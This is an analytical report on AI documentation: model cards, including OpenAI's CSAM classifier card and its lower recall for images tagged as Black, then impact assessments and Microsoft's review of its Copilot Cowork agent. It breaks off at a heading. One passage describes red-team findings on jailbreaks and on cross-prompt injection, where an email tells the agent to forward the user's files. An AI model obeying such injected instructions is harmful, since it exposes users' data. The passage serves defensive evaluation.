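On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. The tool is free for organisations that OpenAI has vetted. Platforms mostly find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of verified images. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so detecting it requires a classifier that estimates how likely it is to show abuse. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives reports of such material.

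The card follows the 2018 template loosely. It has sections on architecture, data, training, evaluation, demographic performance, intended uses and known limitations, but none headed ethical considerations. It also adds sections on definitions, removing duplicates and fitting the classifier into a wider child-safety system, among others. Duplicates matter because nearly identical pictures in the training and test sets inflate the model's test score.

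The most important result is in the demographic section. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. These are recall rates, so out of every 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 tagged as Black, which is two and a half to four times the 97 to 155 it would miss in the other groups.

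If a tenth of the test images had the Black tag and recall on the rest averaged 88%, overall recall would still be about 85%.

The gap is too wide to be due to chance unless the group was tiny. Even if only 50 of the test images had the tag, the confidence interval for 61.3% would run from roughly 47% to 74%, still well below 84.5%. But the calculation assumes that the images are independent, and several pictures from one case may be so similar that they count as little more than one.

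It is harder to say how far the result applies outside the test. Rodriguez and colleagues say their warning about Black children applies if the test set is "true to life", but it may not be. The images come from past cases, so they show abuse that somebody has already found. If undiscovered material differs, for instance because existing tools tend to miss it, real recall could be lower for every group.

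The tags are another weak point because they are estimates of race and use US categories, which do not measure skin tone or any other physical trait. Mitchell and colleagues had recommended labels that people choose for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as perceived. The victims in these images can hardly choose their own. Random tagging errors would mix the groups and make the gap look smaller than it is. But if dark or blurred photographs are both harder to classify and more likely to get the Black tag, some of the gap comes from picture quality.

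The cause of the racial gap is also unclear. The training data may contain too few Black children, or the images tagged as Black may differ from the others in some other way. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card also reports weaker results for the youngest children. If a larger share of the images tagged as Black show very young children, age explains part of the racial gap. Results broken down by race and age together could show whether this is the case.

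A platform may still catch some of the missed images through hash matching or user reports, and it can lower the threshold if it has enough reviewers to handle the extra false alarms. Without the card, its safety team would have had no reason to plan for the gap.

### Precision on real traffic

Recall is only half of what such a team needs. It also has to know how many harmless images its reviewers will look at for each abusive one, and a test set is a poor guide to this. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision on test images can differ greatly from precision on real uploads. The reason is the one that separated the two groups of smiling faces, in a more extreme form. If a share *p* of all images are abusive, then

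precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

A hypothetical classifier that detects abuse images with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99% on a test set that is half abuse images. The same classifier would have a precision of under 1% on a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive. In a million uploads, it would flag 90 of the 100 abuse images, along with 9,999 harmless ones.

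OpenAI therefore ran a second evaluation on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is not separate evidence, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision about 1.9 times as high. Both figures are relative, so precision could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, which would mean very different workloads for reviewers.

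Three companies that tried the classifier early gave results that look comparable but are not:

- fal, which hosts image and video generators, had reviewers confirm 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That is precision, but only for the images about which the classifier was surest.
- SafetyKit, which sells content review software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That is recall, for one kind of material.
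- invideo AI, which makes a video generator, banned someone in one of every four flagged cases. That depends on the company's rules on bans as well as on the classifier.

OpenAI also acknowledges the card's limits. For example, it had not tested the classifier on video, so a short-video platform would have to run its own trial first.

### Why rivals have not published

ROOST calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had complained in April, in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, that the field had none, although cards were already normal elsewhere in machine learning. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect new abuse material. Two of these, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, account for most of the use that platforms have disclosed.

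Buyers often cannot even find out how a product works. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. This second approach avoids handling illegal material but can fail when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. A safety engineer who does not know which kind she has bought cannot tell which images it is likely to miss.

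François and colleagues attribute this lack of disclosure partly to weak competition. Good documentation wins customers when hundreds of similar models compete for developers, but a company with three or four rivals and customers who rarely switch gains little from it. They also describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which the first company to publish imperfect results looks exceptionally flawed because there are no competitors' results to compare them with. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism or legal liability if they admit which children their tools fail to protect.

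OpenAI's case bears this out. It is now the only developer with a published figure as bad as 61.3%, although outsiders can't tell whether other companies' classifiers do better or worse. Critics who treat the number as a scandal peculiar to OpenAI would give the others a good reason to stay quiet. Rodriguez and colleagues more sensibly argue that OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the gap and should now investigate and reduce it. Their argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but two of them do have an interest in the matter. Mitchell proposed model cards, and François is the founding president of ROOST, whose review software OpenAI's classifier connected to at launch.

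One objection to publishing results is that offenders could use them to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that, in computer security, determined attackers find weaknesses anyway and several layers of defence protect better than secrecy. This is only partly convincing, because an offender cannot freely experiment with a tool that only vetted organisations may use, so secrecy probably protects more here than it does for ordinary software. The objection is a stronger reason to withhold fine technical detail than to withhold recall by race, which would be of little help to an offender but very useful to a platform deciding where to add human review.

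The other objection is that there is no common test. Possessing the images is illegal in most countries, so researchers cannot simply assemble a benchmark and share it. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive results by type of content and by group, in a standard format, without seeing the images. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card. Mitchell and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a card is only as reliable as the people who fill it in, a weakness that such a server would address. They did not expect standards to become strict enough to prevent misleading results, and recommended outside audits alongside the cards.

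### Models without a single task

Model cards suit these classifiers because each performs a single task. A smile detector has two possible outputs, which a person can check against the photograph, and the people it might treat differently are the people pictured. These conditions mostly hold even for a task as sensitive as detecting abuse images.

They do not hold for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a product that researches questions, operates a web browser, runs code and reads files from services such as Google Drive. If a user asks it to plan a trip to a conference, many different plans would be acceptable, and others would be acceptable except for their price. Without true negatives to count, an evaluator cannot calculate a false positive rate. It is also unclear whether the relevant group is that of the user, someone the user asks about, or someone who receives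 an email the agent has written.

Mitchell and colleagues did allow for models whose output is not a yes or no. A card for a translation system could compare translation quality across groups, and one for a speech recognition system could compare the share of words it gets wrong. But each of these systems performs a single task. A developer that tested a general-purpose model on 20 tasks, each in 10 languages and for 8 groups of people, would have 1,600 combinations. At 200 examples each, it would have to grade 320,000 answers for every new version, and users would still bring tasks that were not among the 20.

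The intended use section is also much less useful for a general assistant, because a list of the assistant's intended uses rules out very little. A card for a narrower model can rule out a specific product with a statement such as "Not suitable for emotion detection". A company that uses a general model for one purpose, such as sorting job applications, can still write a useful card because it knows the task and roughly who will apply. The developer of the underlying model knows neither, and the largest developers now publish long release reports instead of model cards.

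## Impact assessment templates: documenting effects on people

In an impact assessment, a team lists the people whom a particular use of a system would affect and tries to predict how it could help or hurt them. A hospital that installs software to allocate its beds knows who these people are, but the developer of a general-purpose model rarely does. The list also includes people who never use the product, such as a patient whose bed depends on a prediction she never sees. A model card reports how a finished model did in tests, whereas a team can write an impact assessment before it has built anything, when it is still easy to drop a feature or the whole project.

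Companies publish model cards for customers and researchers, but they usually keep impact assessments private, as these require more candour. Microsoft has published its blank impact assessment form and a guide to filling it in, but outsiders seldom see a completed copy. Governments are sometimes more open, and the real assessments examined below all come from government bodies.

### The five parts of Microsoft's form

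Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is 17 pages long when blank. Its first part, system information, records who wrote the assessment, the planned date of each stage from planning to retirement, what the system does and why, and the countries and languages it will cover. This part ends with a list of intended uses, each of which names a user, a task and a setting. One feature can have several uses. Microsoft's guide gives two for face recognition, letting staff into an office and greeting customers in a bank or hotel lobby. A mistake in the first can lock an employee out of work, while the second affects customers who may not want to be identified at all.

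The team completes the second part once for each intended use. It explains why the system is a good solution to the problem, then fills in a table of stakeholders with the potential benefits and harms for each. It also identifies demographic groups that might get worse service, lose out on resources or appear in demeaning outputs. It then answers four multiple-choice questions about the maturity of the technology, the complexity of the task, the role of humans and the unpredictability of the setting. Each option has a description, and most have an example. For task complexity, a spelling checker counts as simple and a system that writes prose from a user's prompts counts as complex.

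The third part, adverse impact, covers uses that law or company policy restricts, uses the team did not design for, known limitations, predictable failures and misuse. It ends with three yes-or-no questions, which Microsoft calls Sensitive Use triggers. The answer is yes if use or misuse of the system could:

- affect someone's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare;
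- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine anyone's human rights.

If a team answers yes to any question, it must report the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for extra review. The word "could" sets a low threshold. The questions also cover misuse, so a team cannot answer no merely because its terms of service forbid the harmful use.

The fourth part, data requirements, has two questions. The team first defines what data the system needs, given its uses, the people concerned and the places where it will run, and then judges whether existing datasets meet those needs. In one of the guide's examples, a model trained in British hospitals to predict length of stay needs retraining before a hospital elsewhere can rely on it.

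In the fifth part, the summary of impact, the team lists every harm it has identified in one table. It matches each harm, where possible, to one of the 17 goals in the company's internal Responsible AI Standard and adds an initial idea for reducing the harm. Reviewers then sign off before development begins. The team must update the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

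The summary table has no column for how likely or how severe a harm is. A confusing menu and a missed diagnosis would each get one row, so apart from the three triggers, the form gives reviewers little help in distinguishing minor harms from serious ones.

### From a hospital bed to a mitigation

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) applies these steps to an invented product, the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System (HEROS). HEROS predicts how long patients will stay, and the hospital uses the predictions to assign beds and plan nurses' shifts. Its training data came from one hospital's records of past patients, their surgery and their stays.

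The team begins by listing every use it can think of, however outlandish. The two intended uses are assigning beds to surgery patients and scheduling shifts. Two are unsupported: staff could turn patients away because HEROS predicts a full ward, and insurers could refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay. The fifth is a misuse, in which staff hack the system to change their shifts. The team decides that all five meet the definition of a sensitive use and submits HEROS for review.

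The team then identifies the stakeholders in bed assignment. One member suggests patients are the end users, but a colleague points out that staff operate the system and patients are the people it makes predictions about. The team lists emergency patients separately from those with scheduled surgery. Predictions for emergency patients may be less accurate, partly because some arrive without a medical history, and the staff handling them may be under more stress. The team leaves out past patients, whose anonymised records trained the model, because it thinks the system can no longer affect them.

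A patient with scheduled surgery benefits from knowing roughly how long to arrange childcare for. To find harms, the team works through a set of prompts based on Microsoft's AI principles. For a prompt about human oversight, the team considers how a wrong prediction could cut a patient's recovery short if HEROS assigns beds automatically. For another, about whether people can interpret the output, it considers how staff could misread a prediction, with the same result.

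The team's best finding comes from a prompt about fairness. Patients on low incomes may have left hospital early because they could not afford to stay. A model trained on their records would predict short stays for similar patients, including some with severe needs, who might then not get a bed. The team matches this harm to the goal on allocating resources. It plans to compare the system's performance and predictions for low-income patients with those for everyone else, and to reconsider the design if it finds a disparity.

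That plan could easily fail. Suppose everyone needs five days in bed after a certain operation, but low-income patients have usually gone home after three. A model that predicts three days for them and five for everyone else would be accurate for both groups, so comparing error rates would not reveal the problem. Comparing the predictions would show the gap but not whether it was justified, because the hospital recorded how long people stayed, not how long they needed to. The remedy is to predict something else, such as medical need, and perhaps to collect new data for it. A good reason to ask early is that the team can still make these changes before development begins.

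### A completed form: New Zealand's GovGPT

A real example is the form that Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, completed in 2024 for a chatbot called GovGPT. Microsoft was a partner in the project. The form became public under the country's Official Information Act.

In *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland describe a pilot that answers questions about government services. GovGPT searches an index of public websites and passes what it finds to an OpenAI model, which writes an answer with citations. In their technical answers, the authors name the model, GPT-4o, and explain that the project calls it through a global deployment because no Australian data centre offers it. The index would initially cover mainly information for small businesses. The team planned to store no personal information, clear sessions daily and require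 users to accept a pop-up notice about the tool's limits. A privacy officer could use these answers to work out where a user's question is sent and what happens to it afterwards.

The answers about people are much less detailed. The form lists one intended use, "Public information searching by New Zealanders", which covers anyone in the country with any question a government website might answer. A wrong answer would harm a business owner looking for a grant differently from a civil servant checking a regulation, but the form puts them in the same row. The list of languages in the answer on quality of service is still a placeholder, "[INSERT]".

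Several answers also conflict with others in the same document.

| Answer | Elsewhere in the form |
|---|---|
| The setting is simple, with limited possible inputs | Anyone can type a question on a public website, in any major language |
| The task is only moderately complex | The template's own example of a complex task is writing prose from a user's prompt |
| The goal on informing decisions does not apply | People may act on the answers, in decisions about themselves, their families and their businesses |
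| Disclosing that users are talking to an AI is "N/A", partly because there will be no audio or video | Planned features include spoken output and perhaps a digital avatar, and the summary marks the goal as applicable |
| Users will get equal quality of service "where possible" | Performance is lower in languages with less data |

A careful reviewer could have spotted these conflicts without technical knowledge and sent the form back within an hour. The document names two reviewers, but the sign-off table and the date of the last update are blank. The released copy may be a draft, but if it is final, the project went ahead without the only check the form provides for.

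The team answered no to all three sensitive-use triggers, but yes looks like the better answer to the first, which covers systems that *could* affect access to benefits, services or opportunities. One of GovGPT's ready-made questions was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?", and a wrong answer might stop someone who qualifies for support from applying. The team had a stronger case that a separate fairness goal did not apply, because that goal covers only systems that directly affect how somebody allocates resources, and GovGPT awarded no grants.

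The agency reasoned about decisions that the outputs "should not be considered advice nor representation", and it planned to say so in the terms of use. A disclaimer may limit the agency's liability and persuade some users to check the source. But it does not help a person who believes the answer, and the tool's whole purpose was to spare people from reading the complicated websites where they would have to check it.

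The summary of impact lists one harm, biased information. It omits wrong answers, which the team had discussed two parts earlier, although Microsoft instructs teams to gather potential harms from the whole document. To address bias, the team proposes adjusting the chatbot's instructions over time and ultimately improving the source websites, many of which belong to other agencies.

Whitman and colleagues may have thought harder about harms than the summary suggests. Officials withheld the contents of the stakeholder table under an exemption for "free and frank opinions", so outsiders cannot read a part that Microsoft considers among the most important. The exemption exists to let officials be candid, and the redaction is perhaps evidence that they were. But if the table lists several harms, most of them never reached the summary, where each would have needed a mitigation.

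Some of the weakness comes from the template itself. In the box on fitness for purpose, the team wrote that GovGPT finds information "much more effectively and quickly than existing tools", but cited no test to support this. The guide suggests evidence such as surveys, experiments and focus groups, but the template has only an empty box. No field requires an error rate, the number of test questions or a result for each language, so a reader cannot tell how often GovGPT was right in English, let alone in Māori.

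Timing was another problem. The schedule put design, development and testing in August 2024, before a demonstration at a summit on 11 September. The form links to a video of a demo, so the team was still working on the form after a version of the chatbot existed. By then, the answers could more easily change the wording of a pop-up than the decision to build a chatbot.

### Canada's score

Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a permit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

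| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score, then deducts 15% from that score if it has at least 80% of the available mitigation points. The result as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

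A tool for extending study permits can serve as an example. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports that Canada's immigration department gave it a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. With the current maximums, the calculation is:

- Mitigation: 69 / 77 = 89.6%, which is above 80%, so the deduction applies.
- Current score: 58 × 0.85 = 49.3.
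- Percentage: 49.3 / 169 = 29.2%, which is Level II.

Without the deduction, the tool would have scored 34.3% and still been at Level II. The deduction matters only near a boundary, where a single mitigation point can change the level. For example, a project with 45 risk points scores 26.6%, which is Level II. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 22.6%, which is Level I, but with 61, just under 80%, it stays at Level II.

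The level determines what the department must do next. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), at least one qualified expert must review projects at Level II and above, and at least two must review those at Level IV. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. It must also publish the final assessment, whatever the level. This makes the Canadian tool more useful to outsiders than Microsoft's form, since a journalist can read the department's reasoning without filing an information request.

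A single score also makes projects look more comparable than they are. Points from different areas are added together, so the total can be low even when a system severely affects a few people. An average error rate can hide a high error rate for a small group in the same way. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a team that investigated its system and found a problem can score higher than a team that never investigated.

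### Thirty points for a benefits tool

Employment and Social Development Canada's published form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, shows how the points accumulate. It covers a model that sorts old claims for unemployment benefit. New information about a claim, such as a corrected employment record, can mean that the claimant received too much or too little. The department had been receiving about 300,000 such cases a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the cases where it predicts no change and give the rest to officers.

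The form, which uses an older version of the questionnaire, gives the project 30 risk points and Level I. Questions about data account for 18 of those points. Using several data sources and connecting to other IT systems added four points each. The effect on claimants' economic interests added one point, because the assessor rated it "little to no impact".

The explanation beside that rating undermines it. The model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", and at worst, it puts someone who is due a higher benefit in the no-change group, and that person loses money. The 90% is also ambiguous. If it is precision, one in ten of the cases that the model marks for closing should have led to a change. Some of those changes would have corrected overpayments, but others would have given people who had lost their jobs money they were owed. If it is recall, the model finds 90% of the unchanged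 claims, and the figure doesn't show how many underpaid claimants it overlooks.

As safeguards, officers checked a random sample of the cases that the model marked as unchanged, and they recalculated any claim if the claimant contacted the department. But claimants who did not know they were owed more had little reason to call. The assessor also recorded that claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that nobody outside the federal government had been consulted. Six of the written answers are the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including those meant to explain why the effects on people's rights and dignity would be slight.

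At Level I, the department needed no peer review, no notice to claimants and no analysis of how the tool affects different groups. But another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes what seems to be the same tool or a closely related one, in partly identical words, and puts it at Level II with only 27 points. Most likely, the questionnaire changed. With today's level boundaries, 27 points would reach Level II only if the maximum score were below about 108, while 30 points would stay at Level I only if the maximum were about 120 or more. A longer questionnaire could therefore have removed the requirement for outside review without making the tool any safer for claimants.

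The questions have since improved. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest major update to 24 June 2025, and *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the new wording. One new question covers the impact on people the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is the worst case for the benefits model. Others cover which clients would suffer most and whether anyone has already complained about the existing service. The assessor must now explain how they reached the rating for rights and which human rights frameworks the team considered. But the same person still chooses a rating between "little to no" and "very high" impact. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, officials at the Treasury Board Secretariat call the tool a work in progress.

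### ISO/IEC 42005 and the EU's assessment

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives general guidance to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers when to carry out and repeat an assessment, how to record effects on individuals, groups and society, and how to fit the work into existing risk management, and it includes a sample template. It mainly adds a common vocabulary, so that a supplier in one country and a customer in another can expect roughly the same contents. The standard is voluntary and lets each organisation judge how serious an impact is.

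Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty falls on the organisation using the system, which is often not the one that built it. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do an assessment for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. Companies must also do one if they use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must all describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify a regulator of the results. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027.

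This moves the assessment closer to the people affected. A hospital in Marseille knows more about its patients than a software company in Seattle does, but it may know much less about the model and will depend on the supplier's documents for that.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

In all of these schemes, the organisation that wants to use the system usually writes the assessment. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and three co-authors centred their criticism on this in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They distinguished harms, which happen to people, from impacts, which are categories that institutions construct to measure and manage harms. Whoever defines the categories can leave some harms out, so an assessment may cover every category and still be useless to the people whose harms it omits. Metcalf and his co-authors argued that affected communities should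 help define impacts.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, reached a related conclusion the same year in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Regulators depend on firms for information about the firms' own systems, so firms inevitably have discretion over what they assess. Their incentives will shape how they use that discretion, and a requirement to look for harms can easily become a requirement only to document the search.

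The public forms mostly support this criticism, though they suggest that the trouble often comes after an impact has been defined. The Canadian assessor wrote down the worst case for claimants, then gave it the lowest rating available. GovGPT's team recognised that the chatbot would give wrong answers but left this out of the summary. In both cases the form's questions had brought out the problem, but the author could still decide that it did not count. Only the invented hospital team clearly shows the earlier failure, when it removes past patients from the list because their data are anonymous. Some of those patients might still have objected to the use of their records, but nobody on the team was in a position to say so.

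Departments have an incentive to underrate their systems, because under the Canadian rules a higher level brings an outside review, for which the Treasury Board Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months. The reviewer first checks the department's answers and confirms the level, which is a sensible safeguard for self-assessment. But Level I projects get no reviewer, so nobody has to check the ratings of the departments most likely to have underrated their systems. Reviewing a random sample of Level I projects would fix this at fairly low cost.

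Defenders of impact assessments reply that even a biased assessor has to think about the questions, and that thinking early changes designs. Selbst, too, supported requiring assessments despite his doubts, in part because the records would teach lawmakers how firms make these decisions. The defenders' claim is plausible. The hospital example shows how early thinking could change a design, and Canada's study permit tool has the kind of design one would hope for. It can approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse it, and any application it can't approve goes to an officer. The department excluded training data from before 2024 because the rules had changed. It also planned to compare error rates between demographic groups, which matters because a group whose applications the tool fails to approve more often would wait longer.

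None of this proves that the questionnaire influenced immigration officials' choices. They had other reasons to avoid automatic refusals, including lawsuits and bad publicity, and might have made the same choices without it. Testing the reply would require comparing a team's plans before and after it answered the questions.

Canada comes close to collecting that evidence. Departments must complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, but they have to publish only the second version. Publishing both would let outsiders see which answers changed and ask departments whose answers never changed to explain why. But a change would not prove that the form caused it, since teams also learn from testing and from their lawyers. For now, the claim that early questions change designs rests on examples and common sense, whereas signed forms show that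 assessors can persuade themselves to dismiss a harm.

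## How companies produce the documents

A blank impact assessment form shows what a product team has to answer, but not who starts the form, who checks the answers or when a case is escalated. Microsoft has described these steps publicly, and its case study of Copilot Cowork, a recent product, shows how the product went through most of them.

Cowork is an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. An office worker types a request, and Cowork sends emails, schedules meetings or writes documents for them. Microsoft opened it to customers in a preview programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

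### From registration to release

The case study is in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published on 1 September 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated article about the company's IT department, describes the everyday workflow in more detail. That department builds tools for employees, so Cowork's developers may have followed slightly different steps.

Engineers start the process by registering a system in an internal portal while they are still designing it. They describe the system and name the "responsible AI champion" who should review it. Champions are employees across the company's divisions who advise product teams and review their impact assessments. The engineers' answers determine the next steps. For example, a plan to publish the system outside the company brings extra requirements.

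Over the past year, Microsoft changed this sorting step for generative AI. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software picks the requirements that apply. Facts should be harder to fudge than a rating of one's own project. The Canadian official who gave the benefits tool's economic impact the lowest rating would have had less leeway if asked how many claimants the tool might underpay. But a wrong answer can exempt a product from requirements it ought to meet, so Microsoft has added quality checks.

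Before launch, the team completes a much longer release assessment. It documents what data the system uses and how much, what harms could result and what the team has done about them. If the system includes generative AI or has a sensitive use, specialists in security, privacy and responsible AI review it too.

Cowork also went through a Sensitive Use review, the extra scrutiny Microsoft gives systems that could affect someone's life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Microsoft gave Cowork's "agentic capabilities" as the reason, although these are not among the three criteria. Presumably an agent that can act through somebody's email account could do some things that meet them. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similar autonomy, so Microsoft seems to treat autonomy as an unofficial fourth criterion.

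The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members attack the company's own products to find weaknesses. They identified several main risks:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules;
- cross-prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's files;
- harmful content;
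- inaccurate or unreliable results.

Cowork's developers tested for these risks and added safeguards. For example, Cowork can access only the files and services that the user can already open, and it flags suspected injections to the user.

### The Office of Responsible AI and the Council

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's Responsible AI Standard and oversees Sensitive Use reviews. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, whose members are corporate vice presidents from across the business. The Council sets direction for the divisions, and division leaders and champions carry out the policy. Microsoft does not describe the Council ruling on individual products, so the Office probably makes the final decision in most cases.

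Microsoft rewrote the Standard during the past year, with contributions from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. Some requirements now apply to every model, platform or application, and others apply only in certain situations, such as when a product is an agent or holds long personal conversations with users. A new chapter covers outside applications that Microsoft adopts. Before using one, a team has to examine what the developer has documented about its uses and limits.

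From July 2025 to June 2026, the company handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019. It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use cases involved systems built for a particular customer. Of these, about 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services.

These figures measure the reviewers' workload but show little about what the reviews achieved, because the total would be the same if reviewers had approved all 450 cases without changes. Microsoft did not report how many products the reviewers rejected, delayed or changed, or how long a review took.

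The case studies are better evidence. When Microsoft reviewed Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the team worried that people would leave out important details. Someone with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot. So the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. In tests of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, staff found that it could depict children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter stricter, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures.

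Both teams changed the product, and one accepted a trade-off to do so. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and staff found the trampoline problem by testing the model, which they might have done without a form.

### What customers can read about Cowork

The public record of Cowork's review consists mainly of the case study and Microsoft's *Application card*, a document for customers and users. The two documents differ in several places.

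| Subject | Annual report | Application card |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for extra review | Agentic capabilities | Not mentioned |
| Models inside | Not named in the case study | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Test results | "A higher degree of resistance", no figures | Names of the measures, no figures |
| Approval | Before Cowork sends or changes anything, unless the user's first instructions already gave permission | Before any sensitive action, unless the user has turned off such prompts for that conversation |
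| Requests it refuses | Evaluating individual employees; profiling people by protected characteristics | "Inappropriate requests" |

The difference over approval matters most, because Microsoft calls the approval system Cowork's primary safety mechanism and its customers need to know exactly when it applies. Suppose a manager types "summarise this report and email it to the sales team". She has arguably given permission already, so under the annual report's description Cowork could send the email without asking. If she had read only the card, she would expect a preview first.

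The missing scores are a more familiar problem. Microsoft lists choosing the wrong recipient as an example of a bad result but doesn't say how often it happened in tests. At a company where Cowork drafts 10,000 emails a day, an error rate of one in 100 would leave employees 100 misaddressed drafts to catch daily, while a rate of one in 100,000 would leave them one every ten days. A customer deciding whether to let staff turn off the approval prompts would want to know which rate is closer to the real one.

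A score alone would not settle the question either, because some of the tests used a language model to grade Cowork's work, a method known as LLM-as-judge. Microsoft acknowledges in its annual report that its researchers found significant gaps in the validity of such grading, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. A useful card would therefore also report how often the automated judge agreed with human graders.

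Two of the three Sensitive Use criteria reappear in the card as warnings to customers to avoid uses that could seriously injure someone or affect a person's access to things like jobs, credit or housing. Reviewers assess whether a product could have these effects, while the card leaves customers to prevent them. The warnings are reasonable, but customers don't learn what the reviewers concluded about Cowork.

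Application cards serve much the same purpose as Microsoft's older Transparency Notes. Microsoft wrote in its note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that includes Cowork, that such notes explain how a technology works and which of its owner's choices affect performance. That assistant now has an application card. The consumer version of Copilot still has a Transparency Note, dated 18 August 2026, in which Microsoft (2026) directs organisations to a card instead. Cards therefore seem to be replacing notes, at least for business products.

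Microsoft published 20 cards for applications and platforms between January 2026 and the annual report. That is far fewer than the 2,500 reviews, but many of the reviews covered single features, which would not each need a card.

### IBM's method and Google's toolkit

At Microsoft, a central office sets the questions and product teams answer them. IBM's researchers instead began by asking future readers what they needed to know, and then asked the people who would supply the facts what they could provide. They then drafted a template, tried it themselves, gave it to the people who would have to complete it, and checked the result with readers. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), by John Richards and colleagues, describes how they produced FactSheets for nearly two dozen models this way.

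This should produce documents that people want to read, and it would probably have caught the approval problem in Cowork's card. But it takes a lot of work, and two teams with different readers may produce templates that nobody can compare. Microsoft reviews dozens of releases a week and could hardly interview readers for each one, but it could for each template. It has done something similar for its new cards, which were informed by research at the University of California, Berkeley, on what developers, users and policymakers want from transparency.

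In *Towards Evaluating and Eliciting High-Quality Documentation for Intelligent Systems* (2020), David Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM proposed dimensions for judging the quality of a finished document, then used them to compare three ways of getting documentation from the people who build a system. In their approach, a document with every field filled in isn't necessarily good, and its quality depends on who reads it.

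Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, takes statistics and test results from a developer's code and puts them into a model card. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found only one project that had used the toolkit to make a model card. Companies may have used it in private code, which the search would have missed. Bhat and colleagues suspect that the toolkit automated the wrong part of the work. It handles numbers well but helps little with intended uses or ethical concerns, which a person has to think about and write down.

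### What practitioners say about their own work

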